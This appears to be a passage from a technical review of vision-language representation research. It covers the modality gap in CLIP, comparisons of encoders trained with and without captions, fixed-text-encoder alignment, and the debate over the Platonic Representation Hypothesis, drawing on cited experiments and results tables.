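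Schrodi and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that training on captions ties a model's vision to language. They trained five models on the digits, and for each one they included a different property, such as colour or thickness, in every caption and the other properties only sometimes. Each model's embeddings grouped the digits mainly by the property that was always in its captions. Most of the 98 published models they examined group photographs by object more than by attribute, even though attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large public collection. Their explanation is that people nearly always name a picture's main object but mention any particular attribute only occasionally. Incomplete captions can therefore both separate pictures from text and group the pictures by what people write about.

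### Two identical encoders that drift apart

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen removed language and the random initial difference between the encoders. They altered two copies of each handwritten digit by rotating, cropping, recolouring and adding noise, then gave one copy to each of two small vision transformers, a common type of image network. These encoders had the same design and starting weights, so they initially gave identical embeddings for identical inputs, but their weights could change separately during training. The researchers trained them with InfoNCE to match the two copies, at fourteen fixed temperatures between 0.01 and 1.

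At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders were 0.75 apart after training, and a linear probe could always tell which one had produced an embedding. The gap fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed about there at higher temperatures, where the probe did no better than guessing. Both encoders saw the same kind of image and no text, so a difference between pictures and language can't have caused the gap. CLIP's temperature falls from 0.07 to 0.01, which is within the range where the digit encoders separated, although the threshold may be different for photographs and captions.

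Mager and colleagues attribute the drift to pairs that the encoders can't match correctly. Suppose an image has two candidate captions and the wrong one scores 0.05 higher than the true one. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this image is about 5.01. Halving all the differences between scores keeps their order but lowers the loss to 2.58. For an image whose true caption is 0.05 ahead, the same change raises the loss only from 0.007 to 0.079. The drop for one mismatched image therefore outweighs the rise for more than thirty correctly matched ones, so training can lower the loss by squeezing the scores together. Each image's possible captions then form a tight cluster some distance from it.

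Squeezing the scores has the same effect as raising the temperature. The digit experiment didn't allow the temperature to rise, but CLIP learns its temperature and could raise it, so the experiment doesn't fully explain CLIP's gap. Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP on full captions and then continued on captions cut to a quarter. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when they let it change. They suggest that a model may use the gap even when its temperature can change, because the temperature affects all pairs alike, while moving individual embeddings can express more uncertainty about some pictures than others. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) also attributes the gap's persistence partly to the learned temperature, and proposes controlling the temperature on a schedule.

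Most of these findings fit one account: a gap forms when the temperature is low and some pairs can't be matched reliably. Incomplete captions make such pairs common, and different random weights create some gap before training starts. An early simulation by Liang and colleagues also fits this account. They placed six image-text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched, and found that at low temperature the loss rose as they moved the image and text groups together. When they removed the mismatch, the rise disappeared.

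### Mixing images and captions in the loss

Mager and colleagues' remedy, xNCE, swaps the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch before computing the loss. The loss then treats some captions as incorrect matches for other captions, and some images as incorrect matches for other images. If the two groups drift apart, a caption becomes more similar to other captions than to its own image, and the loss rises.

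On the digits, swapping half the pairs cut the gap at a temperature of 0.01 from 0.75 to 0.09, but a linear probe then recognised 88.1% of digits instead of 92.2%. The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on COCO in several ways:

| Fine-tuning | Gap | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
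| xNCE, 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

A high temperature closes the gap but ruins the matching. Swapping a few pairs closes most of the gap and does almost no harm, but swapping many lowers accuracy on ImageNet. Swapping a few pairs raised that accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%, but it may only have limited the damage from fine-tuning on COCO. Fine-tuning had probably damaged all four models, since Mistretta and colleagues measured 62.1% on ImageNet for an unmodified CLIP that divides images into coarser patches.

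### Comparing one picture with another

CLIP's loss never compares two images directly. If two photographs each have a cosine similarity of 0.33 with the same caption, each is about 71 degrees from it, and the photographs can be anywhere from 0 to 142 degrees apart. Other captions narrow this range, but only in the directions in which captions differ from one another. Mistretta and colleagues call the result intra-modal misalignment, meaning that the similarity between two images, or between two texts, may not reflect how similar they really are.

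One demonstration used 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats. The researchers first removed every photograph that CLIP misclassified when comparing it with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", leaving only those it matched to the correct text. Then they used each dog photograph to search for other dogs, retrieving as many of the closest photographs as there were dogs to find. On average, 26.8% of the retrieved photographs were cats.

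In a second experiment, Mistretta and colleagues replaced the query image with a text embedding. They put an invented word after "a photo of" and adjusted the numbers representing it until the text encoder's output came close to the image's embedding. When they searched fifteen image collections with this substitute instead of the image, average retrieval quality rose from 39.2 to 41.2 out of 100 for a small CLIP and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one. The substitute can't contain more information than the image embedding it imitates, so they conclude that the gain comes from comparing text with images, as in training. They also used the substitutes to classify images by comparing them with category names. This compares text with text, and the small CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4%.

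For SLIP, whose training does compare images with images, using the invented word instead of the image embedding made almost no difference. This supports the explanation, although a gain of two or three points is modest. The invented word may also help by filtering out details that don't matter for finding the same kind of object. Ordinary captions worked much less well. On five of the collections, searching with a caption from the best of three captioning models scored 16.3, compared with 38.5 for the image embedding and 40.2 for the invented word. CLIP's image embeddings evidently contain a lot of information that a short caption leaves out.

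### Does closing the gap help?

Grassucci and colleagues argue that closing the gap between image and text embeddings helps with grouping but hardly matters for finding a particular match. Finding the right caption depends only on which caption scores highest, and an equal offset for all captions doesn't change their order. Grouping images and captions by topic depends on actual distances, and a gap makes every mixed group wider. In their standard CLIP-style model trained on COCO, the nearest neighbours of a text query were all texts. The researchers added two terms to the loss, one that pulls true pairs together and one that spreads the pairs out. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.03, and a score for how well clusters matched the real categories rose from 13.0 to 23.6 out of 100. However, the right match came first less often, 70.3% of the time instead of 74.6%.

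Chowers and colleagues close the gap between image and text embeddings without any training. They move all the caption embeddings towards the images, but only in directions perpendicular to the differences between captions, so each image's nearest caption stays the same. Accuracy did not change, as their proof predicts, and the models changed their answers less often when the researchers added noise to the embeddings or stored them with less precision. Accuracy on reworded answers to questions about pictures also improved. This evidence suggests that the gap is a defect, but one that is fairly easy to repair.

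Earlier results were mixed. Liang and colleagues found that widening CLIP's gap from 0.82 to 0.97 made the model less likely to assign crime-related or animal labels to photographs of faces, with almost no loss of accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap correlated with slightly better performance across 98 models, because larger models tend to have both. When they controlled for such factors, a smaller gap correlated with better performance. Methods for changing the gap can also change other things. Liang and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to length 1 after shifting them, which can alter the ranking of captions, and retraining alters much more than the gap. Studies that claim to close the gap can therefore get opposite results without contradicting each other.

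### What separate regions show about coupling

The gap is weak evidence against coupling. Adding the extra number a changes every similarity between two images from s to (1 − a²)s + a². This preserves the pattern of similarities, so representational similarity analysis gives the same correlation with or without such a gap. A model could arrange its images just as it arranges their descriptions and still keep the two in separate regions. Two encoders trained only on digits also ended up in separate regions, so a gap can form without a difference between vision and language.

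The arrangement within each region is more informative, and it offers less support for a shared structure. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each category in five sets of images and did the same for text. For each category, they then ranked the others by closeness, once using the image averages and once using the text averages, and compared the two rankings. On their scale, 0 means identical rankings and 0.5 is the average for two random rankings. CLIP scored 0.34 on a set of ten categories and about 0.50 on four sets of a hundred, and SigLIP scored about 0.50 on all five. That is surprisingly little agreement for models that match images with text so well. Part of the reason may be that the measure gives the order of distant categories as much weight as the order of near ones, and most of a ranking of a hundred categories by distance from "dog" is probably arbitrary.

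CLIP's images and texts share a space in the sense that an image's similarity to one caption can be compared with its similarity to another. Training only rewards getting these comparisons right, so a picture and its description don't have to be at the same point, and the distances among pictures don't have to match the distances among texts.

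## Training the same encoder with and without captions

A finished model's embeddings do not show which parts of their arrangement came from captions. To find out, researchers have to train encoders that differ only in whether their training included captions. Comparing published models cannot isolate the effect of captions, because the models were trained on such different amounts of data. Counting repeats, SigLIP was trained on 40 billion images, roughly a hundred times as many as the original DINO. The gap between CLIP and DINO is smaller but still large.

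### Ten million shared images

Liu and colleagues removed the difference in data. They trained a CLIP and a DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web pictures, going through the whole set 20 times. Both encoders were vision transformers of a standard size, ViT-B/16, which cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes on the frozen encoders gave these accuracies:

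| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ten broad categories | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |

The published CLIP scored 3.4 points higher than the published DINO on ImageNet and 19.6 points higher on cars. With equal data, the ImageNet lead disappeared and the lead on cars was 20.6 points. So the published CLIP probably scored higher on ImageNet because it had more training data, and higher on cars because it learned from captions. Web captions often give a car's make and model, which may be why they help so much with cars. But captions did not help with flowers, and Liu and colleagues did not count how often the captions named cars, birds or flowers.

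To see how the two encoders organise pictures, they searched the 10 million images for pairs that one encoder gave a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the other below 0.5. Pairs that only CLIP placed close together tended to show the same kind of object, or the same printed text, in different styles and settings. Pairs that only DINO placed close together shared colours or visual style. This is a little surprising, because DINO is trained to match recoloured copies of an image, which should make it less sensitive to colour. Perhaps CLIP is even less sensitive to colour, which would fit Schrodi and colleagues' finding that CLIP models group photographs by object more than by attribute.

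Striking pairs of images can be cherry-picked, so Liu and colleagues added two small measurements. Between images that each showed a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, which means CLIP separated the characters more. Between images of simple patterns, such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 for CLIP and 0.478 for DINO. They take this to mean that DINO is better at separating patterns, but the difference is only 0.019. Average similarity also depends on how narrow a range of directions a model's embeddings occupy, whatever the pictures show. The result for letters and digits is more convincing because it agrees with what happened when the encoders had to read.

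For that test, they put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a widely used recipe for building VLMs, and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions from 20 benchmarks. The CLIP and DINO versions did about equally well on general questions (46.2% and 46.0%), reasoning (41.2% and 41.5%), and documents and charts (33.2% and 33.1%). On the two benchmarks about reading text in images, the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%.

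These VLMs used Vicuna-7B as their language model. When Liu and colleagues paired the same encoders with Qwen2-7B instead, the gap in reading shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8, and CLIP took a lead of 3.9 points on general questions, where there had been none. The size of an encoder's advantage and the kind of question it appears on therefore depend on the language model.

### Two billion shared images

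Fan and colleagues made the same comparison at a scale closer to that of commercial encoders. They trained two series of encoders, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a collection built for training CLIP-style models. One series learned from the images alone by the DINOv2 method, while the other, CLIP, also received the captions. The researchers then attached each frozen encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B Instruct, and tested the result on 16 benchmarks in four equally weighted groups. One group covers printed text and charts, and another, called "vision-centric", covers skills such as counting and judging position and depth.

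| Parameters | Average, CLIP | Average, images only | Text and charts, CLIP | Text and charts, images only | Vision-centric, CLIP | Vision-centric, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
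| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | 35.3 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

CLIP's average stopped rising at 3 billion parameters. The image-only average rose with each increase in model size and passed CLIP's at 5 billion. The final lead of 0.9 points is small compared with the noise in these scores. On MathVista, one of the 16 benchmarks, CLIP scored 20.1 at 2 billion parameters and 11.8 at 3 billion, which moves the overall average by about half a point. The steady rise of the image-only models is therefore better evidence than the exact size at which they overtook CLIP.

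Larger image-only models scored higher only when their training images were varied. Those trained on ImageNet averaged about 46 at every size from 1 to 5 billion parameters. More training on web images also helped, and the largest image-only model averaged 55.2 after 8 billion views instead of 2 billion. Its score on text and charts rose from 31.4 to 39.4, which Fan and colleagues report is level with a CLIP model of the same size.

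Encoders that never receive a caption can learn to read because web pictures are full of writing, such as signs, labels and diagrams. Fan and colleagues tested this explanation by using a small VLM to pick out the pictures that contained text. They trained 2-billion-parameter image-only encoders on the selected pictures, keeping the number of views at 2 billion:

| Training images | Text and charts | Average |
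|---|---|---|
| All images, no captions | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| The 50.3% with any readable text, no captions | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents, no captions | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| All images, with captions (CLIP) | 36.1 | 53.0 |

Selecting the right pictures improved reading more than adding captions to all of them did. But CLIP wasn't trained on the selected pictures, so we can't tell from these figures whether captions would still have helped there. The image-only encoders also had some exposure to language, because a model trained with language had chosen their pictures and the pictures contained printed words. An encoder that learns to tell printed words apart has learned something about written language, even without captions.

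### How the two results fit together

Liu and colleagues found a clear advantage for training with captions, while Fan and colleagues found that this advantage can disappear. The two results agree quite well after accounting for scale. Liu and colleagues' ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, less than a tenth of the smallest model in Fan and colleagues' series, and it saw 200 million images, counting repeats. Fan and colleagues' smaller CLIP models also outperformed their image-only models, mainly on text and charts. Captions seem to help a network learn early which differences between images matter, and a larger image-only network can learn many of the same differences if it sees enough images.

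Liu and colleagues found no gap on questions about documents and charts, whereas Fan and colleagues found a large one in their smaller models. Both of Liu and colleagues' encoders scored only about 33% on these questions, so the test may have been too hard to show a difference.

By 7 billion parameters, the image-only and captioned encoders had nearly the same average score, but the image-only encoder was better at spatial questions and the captioned one at reading. On vision-centric questions, the image-only encoder's lead grew from 1.4 points at 1 billion parameters to 6.0 at 7 billion. Under the filter argument, captions should contribute little to such questions, because people rarely write down which of two chairs is nearer the camera.

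Factors other than captions also shape an encoder's strengths. Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders on the same images. At 5 billion parameters, the autoencoders scored 32.7 on text and charts, compared with 30.2 for the DINOv2 models, but did worse on the other three groups.

### Same captions, different loss

The theory suggests that captions, rather than the contrastive loss, tie vision to language. If so, changing the loss while keeping the captions should matter little. When Liu and colleagues replaced InfoNCE with SigLIP's loss, the average across their 20 benchmarks fell from 41.4% to 40.8%. This is a weak test, because SigLIP's loss also compares images with mismatched captions.

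*LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) uses no wrong captions in training. A small network predicts a caption's embedding from the image's embedding, and another predicts in the opposite direction. Each encoder learns only from its own predictions and treats the other's output as a fixed target. An extra loss term keeps the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, since otherwise the encoders could make every prediction correct by giving all inputs the same embedding. Pulling each true pair together without the predictors worked badly, even with this extra term. Kuhn and colleagues think this is because captions are coarse, so image and caption embeddings that must match can share little visual detail.

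One study compared its method with CLIP and SigLIP, training the same ViT-B/16 encoder on the same 92 million captioned images for 819 million views. Linear probes on the single vector for the whole picture gave about equal results for all three, so the choice of loss had little effect on how much category information that vector contained. CLIP and SigLIP were better at classifying pictures by comparing them with category names, which is close to what their losses reward. The new method was better on tasks that use the patch vectors, including outlining objects and answering questions when the frozen encoder was part of a VLM.

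A network can also learn from captions by being trained to write them. Radford and colleagues found this slower than matching captions to images, but *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning* (2025) credits CapPa, a method from 2023, with showing that captioning can compete with contrastive training on large datasets. In *OpenVision 2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) started from an encoder trained with both losses and dropped the text encoder and the contrastive loss. The VLM scored 68.9 with the new encoder and 68.3 with an original encoder of the same size on reading text in photographs, 73.4 and 73.3 on a general test, and 62.3 and 68.0 on charts. They also rewrote the training captions and hid two-thirds of the visual vectors from the caption writer, so the change in loss alone doesn't explain these differences.

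Brown and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, pretraining the same 0.4-billion-parameter encoder in four ways on the same images and with the same amount of computation. They then trained each version further, together with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Unlike plain captioning, CapPa requires the network, for most of its loss, to predict all the words at once without seeing any of them. The ImageNet column shows probe results from before the joint training, and the other columns show question-answering results from after it.

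| Encoder pretraining | ImageNet | Average, all questions | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching captions | 73.0 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Writing captions | 72.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 |
| Writing captions, CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 50.1 |
| Images only | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| None | – | 49.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 |

Training to match captions and training to write them produced similar encoders, as the theory would suggest. The image-only encoder scored more than 11 points below the best on ImageNet, but it had the highest average on questions and again did best on the vision-centric ones. Unlike Fan and colleagues' smaller image-only models, it did not trail in reading, probably because Brown and colleagues let the encoder change during joint training, when it could learn from text-prediction errors what it would have learned earlier from captions. When they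 froze the caption-matched encoder instead, its score on text and charts fell from 40.3 to 36.6.

Whether captioning or matching works better may also depend on the kind of image and on how the loss uses it. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) reports that on chest X-rays, captioning beat matching on most tasks when both losses used the whole image, but that the order could change when they used local regions.

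### Fixing the language side

Because CLIP trains its image and text encoders together, a good match between them doesn't show which one adapted to the other. In *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the text encoder fixed, so only the image side could adapt. Their method, LIFT, computes the caption embeddings in advance with NV-Embed-V2, a text encoder made from a language model, then trains the image encoder and a small network on top of it to match them. For comparison, they trained a CLIP model with the same image encoder architecture, ViT-B/16, on the same 400 million image-caption pairs, using up to 1.28 billion views.

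Trained on short web captions, LIFT named 58.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly and CLIP 58.4%. An image encoder can evidently learn to fit its representations of pictures to representations of sentences that were fixed before it saw any pictures. Trained on long machine-written captions, LIFT scored 43.6% and CLIP 34.6%. Yang and colleagues think CLIP's small text encoder confuses long captions that share a sentence pattern but differ in meaning.

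LIFT's clearest gains were on SugarCrepe, a test where a model must choose between a correct caption and a near-copy with one thing added, replaced or swapped. Guessing would give 50%. With short captions, LIFT beat CLIP on all seven parts, by 6.8 points on average. When the wrong caption replaced a relation, such as "hangs on" with "leans against", LIFT scored 70.6% and CLIP 61.2%. When it swapped two attributes, LIFT scored 63.4% and CLIP 56.9%. The attribute-swap part comes closest to testing sentence-like coupling, and neither model was far above chance on it.

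These gains may be weak evidence of better vision, because the test uses both encoders and LIFT's text encoder is about a hundred times larger than CLIP's. Better understanding of the captions alone would raise the score. Yang and colleagues tested the image encoders separately by putting each into a VLM. LIFT's scored 57.8 on a broad English benchmark and CLIP's scored 53.3, so some of the gain seems to come from the image encoder. However, LIFT's connector started from the small network trained with its image encoder, which may have helped.

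SugarCrepe has a weakness too, because models can choose many of the right captions from the wording alone. Brown and colleagues tested their complete VLMs on it, scoring each caption by the probability the language model assigned it. On the replaced and swapped captions, the models got 78% to 80% right whatever their encoder's pretraining, but they still got about 65% right when shown an unrelated picture.

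LIFT's performance also depends on the kind of fixed text encoder. When Yang and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model, LIFT classified only 12.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly and was exactly at chance on replaced relations. It reached about 40% on ImageNet with three language models fine-tuned contrastively on text, but only 23.8% with Vicuna, another ordinary language model. This may be why Liu and colleagues gained nothing when they replaced CLIP's text encoder with a frozen Vicuna. The internal states of a model trained only to predict the next word don't seem to be a good target for an image encoder, at least when used unchanged.

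### How CLIP changes during training

Instead of comparing two encoders, one can follow a single encoder as it learns from captions. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, examined saved copies of an OpenCLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder, from its random starting weights to the 65th pass through its data. They measured four things:

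- how often it assigned small photographs to the right one of 100 categories
- how much that accuracy fell when they added noise to the pictures
- how well its similarity scores for original and distorted versions of a picture agreed with people's ratings of the distorted picture's quality
- whether it went by shape or texture when the two conflicted, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin

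Accuracy rose throughout training. Agreement with people's quality ratings, preference for texture and sensitivity to noise were all highest in the first passes through the data and then declined. Human agreement and texture preference had a correlation of 0.85 over training. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues conclude that CLIP first learns surface features, which resemble those behind people's low-level judgements, and later relies more on shape.

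This shift is what one would expect if captions gradually pushed the encoder towards grouping pictures by the kind of thing they show, and it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that CLIP groups pictures by object and DINO by colour and style. But without an image-only model followed in the same way, it is unclear whether captions caused the shift or whether any encoder would make it with longer training. Any two measures that fall steadily over the same 65 passes will correlate strongly, whether or not they have a common cause. The shape and texture test compares pictures with category names, so part of the change could be in the text encoder.

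### Equal scores and different features

CLIP and DINO differ in more than their use of captions, even when they are trained on the same images. In Brown and colleagues' runs, CLIP used one crop of each picture, while DINO used two large crops and eight small ones. The two methods also use different losses, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of captions. Schrodi and colleagues ran a cleaner test on handwritten digits, changing only the content of the captions, but digits are much simpler than photographs.

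Task scores are also a poor guide to what an encoder represents, and in Brown and colleagues' runs the ranking changed from test to test. An image-only encoder may even learn some of what captions supply. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) argues that this happens for relations between words.

Two encoders can also get the same score by using different parts of a picture. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, started two copies of a ViT-B/16 from the same ImageNet weights and trained them on photographs of 200 bird species. One copy learned to name the species, and the other learned to help a language model write descriptions. They then trained both copies to name the species under identical settings. The descriptions did not improve accuracy, but the encoder that had learned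 from them gave more weight to annotated parts such as the beak and wing, and less to the background.

The descriptions in that study mentioned neither the species nor the background, so the encoder had little reason to use the background. The filter argument predicts this, and here the effect survived further training without captions. But the dataset has fewer than 12,000 photographs, and Kibria and Lafond inferred what each encoder used from attention maps, which are only an indirect guide.

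## Vision and language models that were never trained together

A vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text sometimes represent the same things as similar. This may be because photographs and sentences both reflect which things occur together in the world, such as dogs and leashes or boats and water. The resemblance between CLIP's visual features and linguistic ones could therefore come partly from these shared patterns, and not only from training on captions.

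Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave this idea its best-known form in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, and for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a network should recover more of the reality behind them as it grows and learns from more data.

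### Counting shared neighbours

Two separately trained networks have unrelated embedding spaces, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network places close together, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they listed the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it. For its caption, they listed the ten other captions that a language model placed closest. If four of those captions belong to images in the first list, the score for that image is 0.4, and the final score is the average over all 1,024. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01, because two random sets of ten from 1,023 rarely overlap.

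Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, including those trained without captions. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement. CLIP's image encoders agreed with language models more than image-only encoders did, but this agreement fell when CLIP was further trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Captions therefore seem to strengthen an agreement that also exists without them.

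### Why separate models might match

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. These reasons don't explain what the networks would converge on. To address that, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made of a sequence of events, each of which produces exactly one image and one text.

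Suppose one network sees only the images and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. As with CLIP, the best similarity score is the pointwise mutual information of the pair plus a constant, but here both members of the pair are images. A second network does the same with the texts. If an event with a dog occurs near an event with a leash eight times as often as chance predicts, then the dog's picture occurs near the leash's picture eight times as often, and so does the dog's sentence near the leash's sentence. Both networks should give the pair a score of log 8, or about 2.08, plus their own constants. For any two events a and b, with images x and texts y,

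f(xₐ) · f(x_b) − c₁ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] = g(yₐ) · g(y_b) − c₂

where f and g are the two encoders. The networks end up with the same table of similarities although neither has seen the other's data.

In a small test, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and compared this arrangement with the one language models learn from text. The two arrangements were roughly alike, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive differences between colours.

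The argument depends on each event having exactly one image and one text, each of which fully identifies it. Real captions don't meet this condition. A photograph of a solar eclipse contains much that no description conveys, and, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, a belief in free speech is hard to express in an image. They expect the amount of information that images and texts share to limit how closely the models can agree. In line with this, agreement rose when they used longer, more detailed captions.

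### Scores that rise with size

A similarity score can also rise with a model's size for reasons unrelated to how well the model represents the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. Even for two sets of random embeddings, the ordinary CKA score grows roughly with the number of embedding dimensions divided by the number of items. With only 1,024 items, a model with high-dimensional embeddings therefore appears slightly similar to any other model.

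The other comes from the search for the best match. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of them exceeded as the threshold τ. The corrected score is

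(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the real score s is below τ. If the threshold is 0.20 and the real score is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than convergence on the overall arrangement, because models with the same neighbourhoods can still arrange them differently.

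### Larger collections, less agreement

A neighbourhood of ten items is not very local when there are only 1,024 to choose from. The closest available match to a photograph of a particular car may be any other vehicle, and a language model may pick the same vehicle for the same lack of alternatives. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, added more images and captions to the collection, so that each model could find closer matches. For the image-only encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the share of common neighbours fell sharply:

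| Collection searched | Ten neighbours | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items from Wikipedia | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items from LAION | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is below one in a million. But in a large collection the two models might find different good matches. The vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed strongly in the same large collections.

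When Koepke and colleagues always took the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is really agreement about broad kinds of things. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point by ordering the criteria for agreement from weak to strict. Under the hypothesis, models agree by the strictest criterion, but the evidence comes from shared neighbours, one of the weaker criteria.

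Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions were limiting agreement by writing descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved at first but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. By representational similarity analysis, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within a single category the figure was 77–85%, which fits less well with the view that the models agree only on broad categories. Recent language models that do better on reasoning tests no longer agree more with the vision model DINOv2, although the earlier trend partly continues for tests closer to plain text prediction.

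Even a solid agreement would leave its cause uncertain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that part of it may come from spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of embeddings share structure but rejects the inference to one underlying reality as unjustified. Another possible explanation is that people took the photographs and wrote the sentences, largely about the same subjects, and put both on the same internet. Koepke and colleagues think that overlapping internet data would produce broad agreement anyway, in which case some of the match reflects what people find worth recording.

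### What a model learns to treat as alike

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue that agreement depends more on which inputs a model learns to treat as alike than on the model's size. They use joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give similar embeddings to two related inputs. As in Kuhn and colleagues' method, an extra loss term keeps the embeddings spread out.

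One study compared text encoders that differed only in the related inputs they were trained to match. The first learned to match different texts about the same image, and the second learned to match two damaged copies of the same text, which share wording as well as subject. With 32-dimensional embeddings, the estimated share of the embedding that depended on the scene rather than the particular caption was 80% for the first encoder, 66% for the second and 61% for a model trained to predict the next word.

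An encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images, scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the original 1,024-item test. Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154, and CLIP's text encoder scored 0.124. The same small network scored 0.111 when trained to predict the next word in the same texts. The 0.184 is the average of three runs and excludes a fourth, with a different setting, that scored 0.121. The average of all four runs, 0.168, is still higher than Qwen2.5's score.

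Balestriero and LeCun correctly describe this as alignment between encoders that never saw each other's data, but the method still used paired information. It requires knowing which texts describe the same image, and two of the three texts for each web image came from a captioning model that uses CLIP to process images. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioning model's texts with paraphrases written without any view of the image, a smaller encoder's score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The gain therefore comes partly from training on captioned images, indirectly through CLIP.

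Their evidence from ordinary language models is cleaner. A method from other researchers searches for a rotation that lines up an image space with a text space using only the shapes of the two spaces, with no matched pairs. With DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, the right category was among the first five guesses for 47.6% of pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, compared with 5% by chance. Their own encoder reached 64.4%. Such a rotation could not work if the two spaces had no structure in common.

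Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, under ideal conditions, separately trained encoders learn the same embedding up to a rotation if their related inputs connect the same states of the world and the best solution is unique up to rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the uniqueness condition generally fails when two related inputs always show exactly the same state, which seems to be the case the theorem is meant for.

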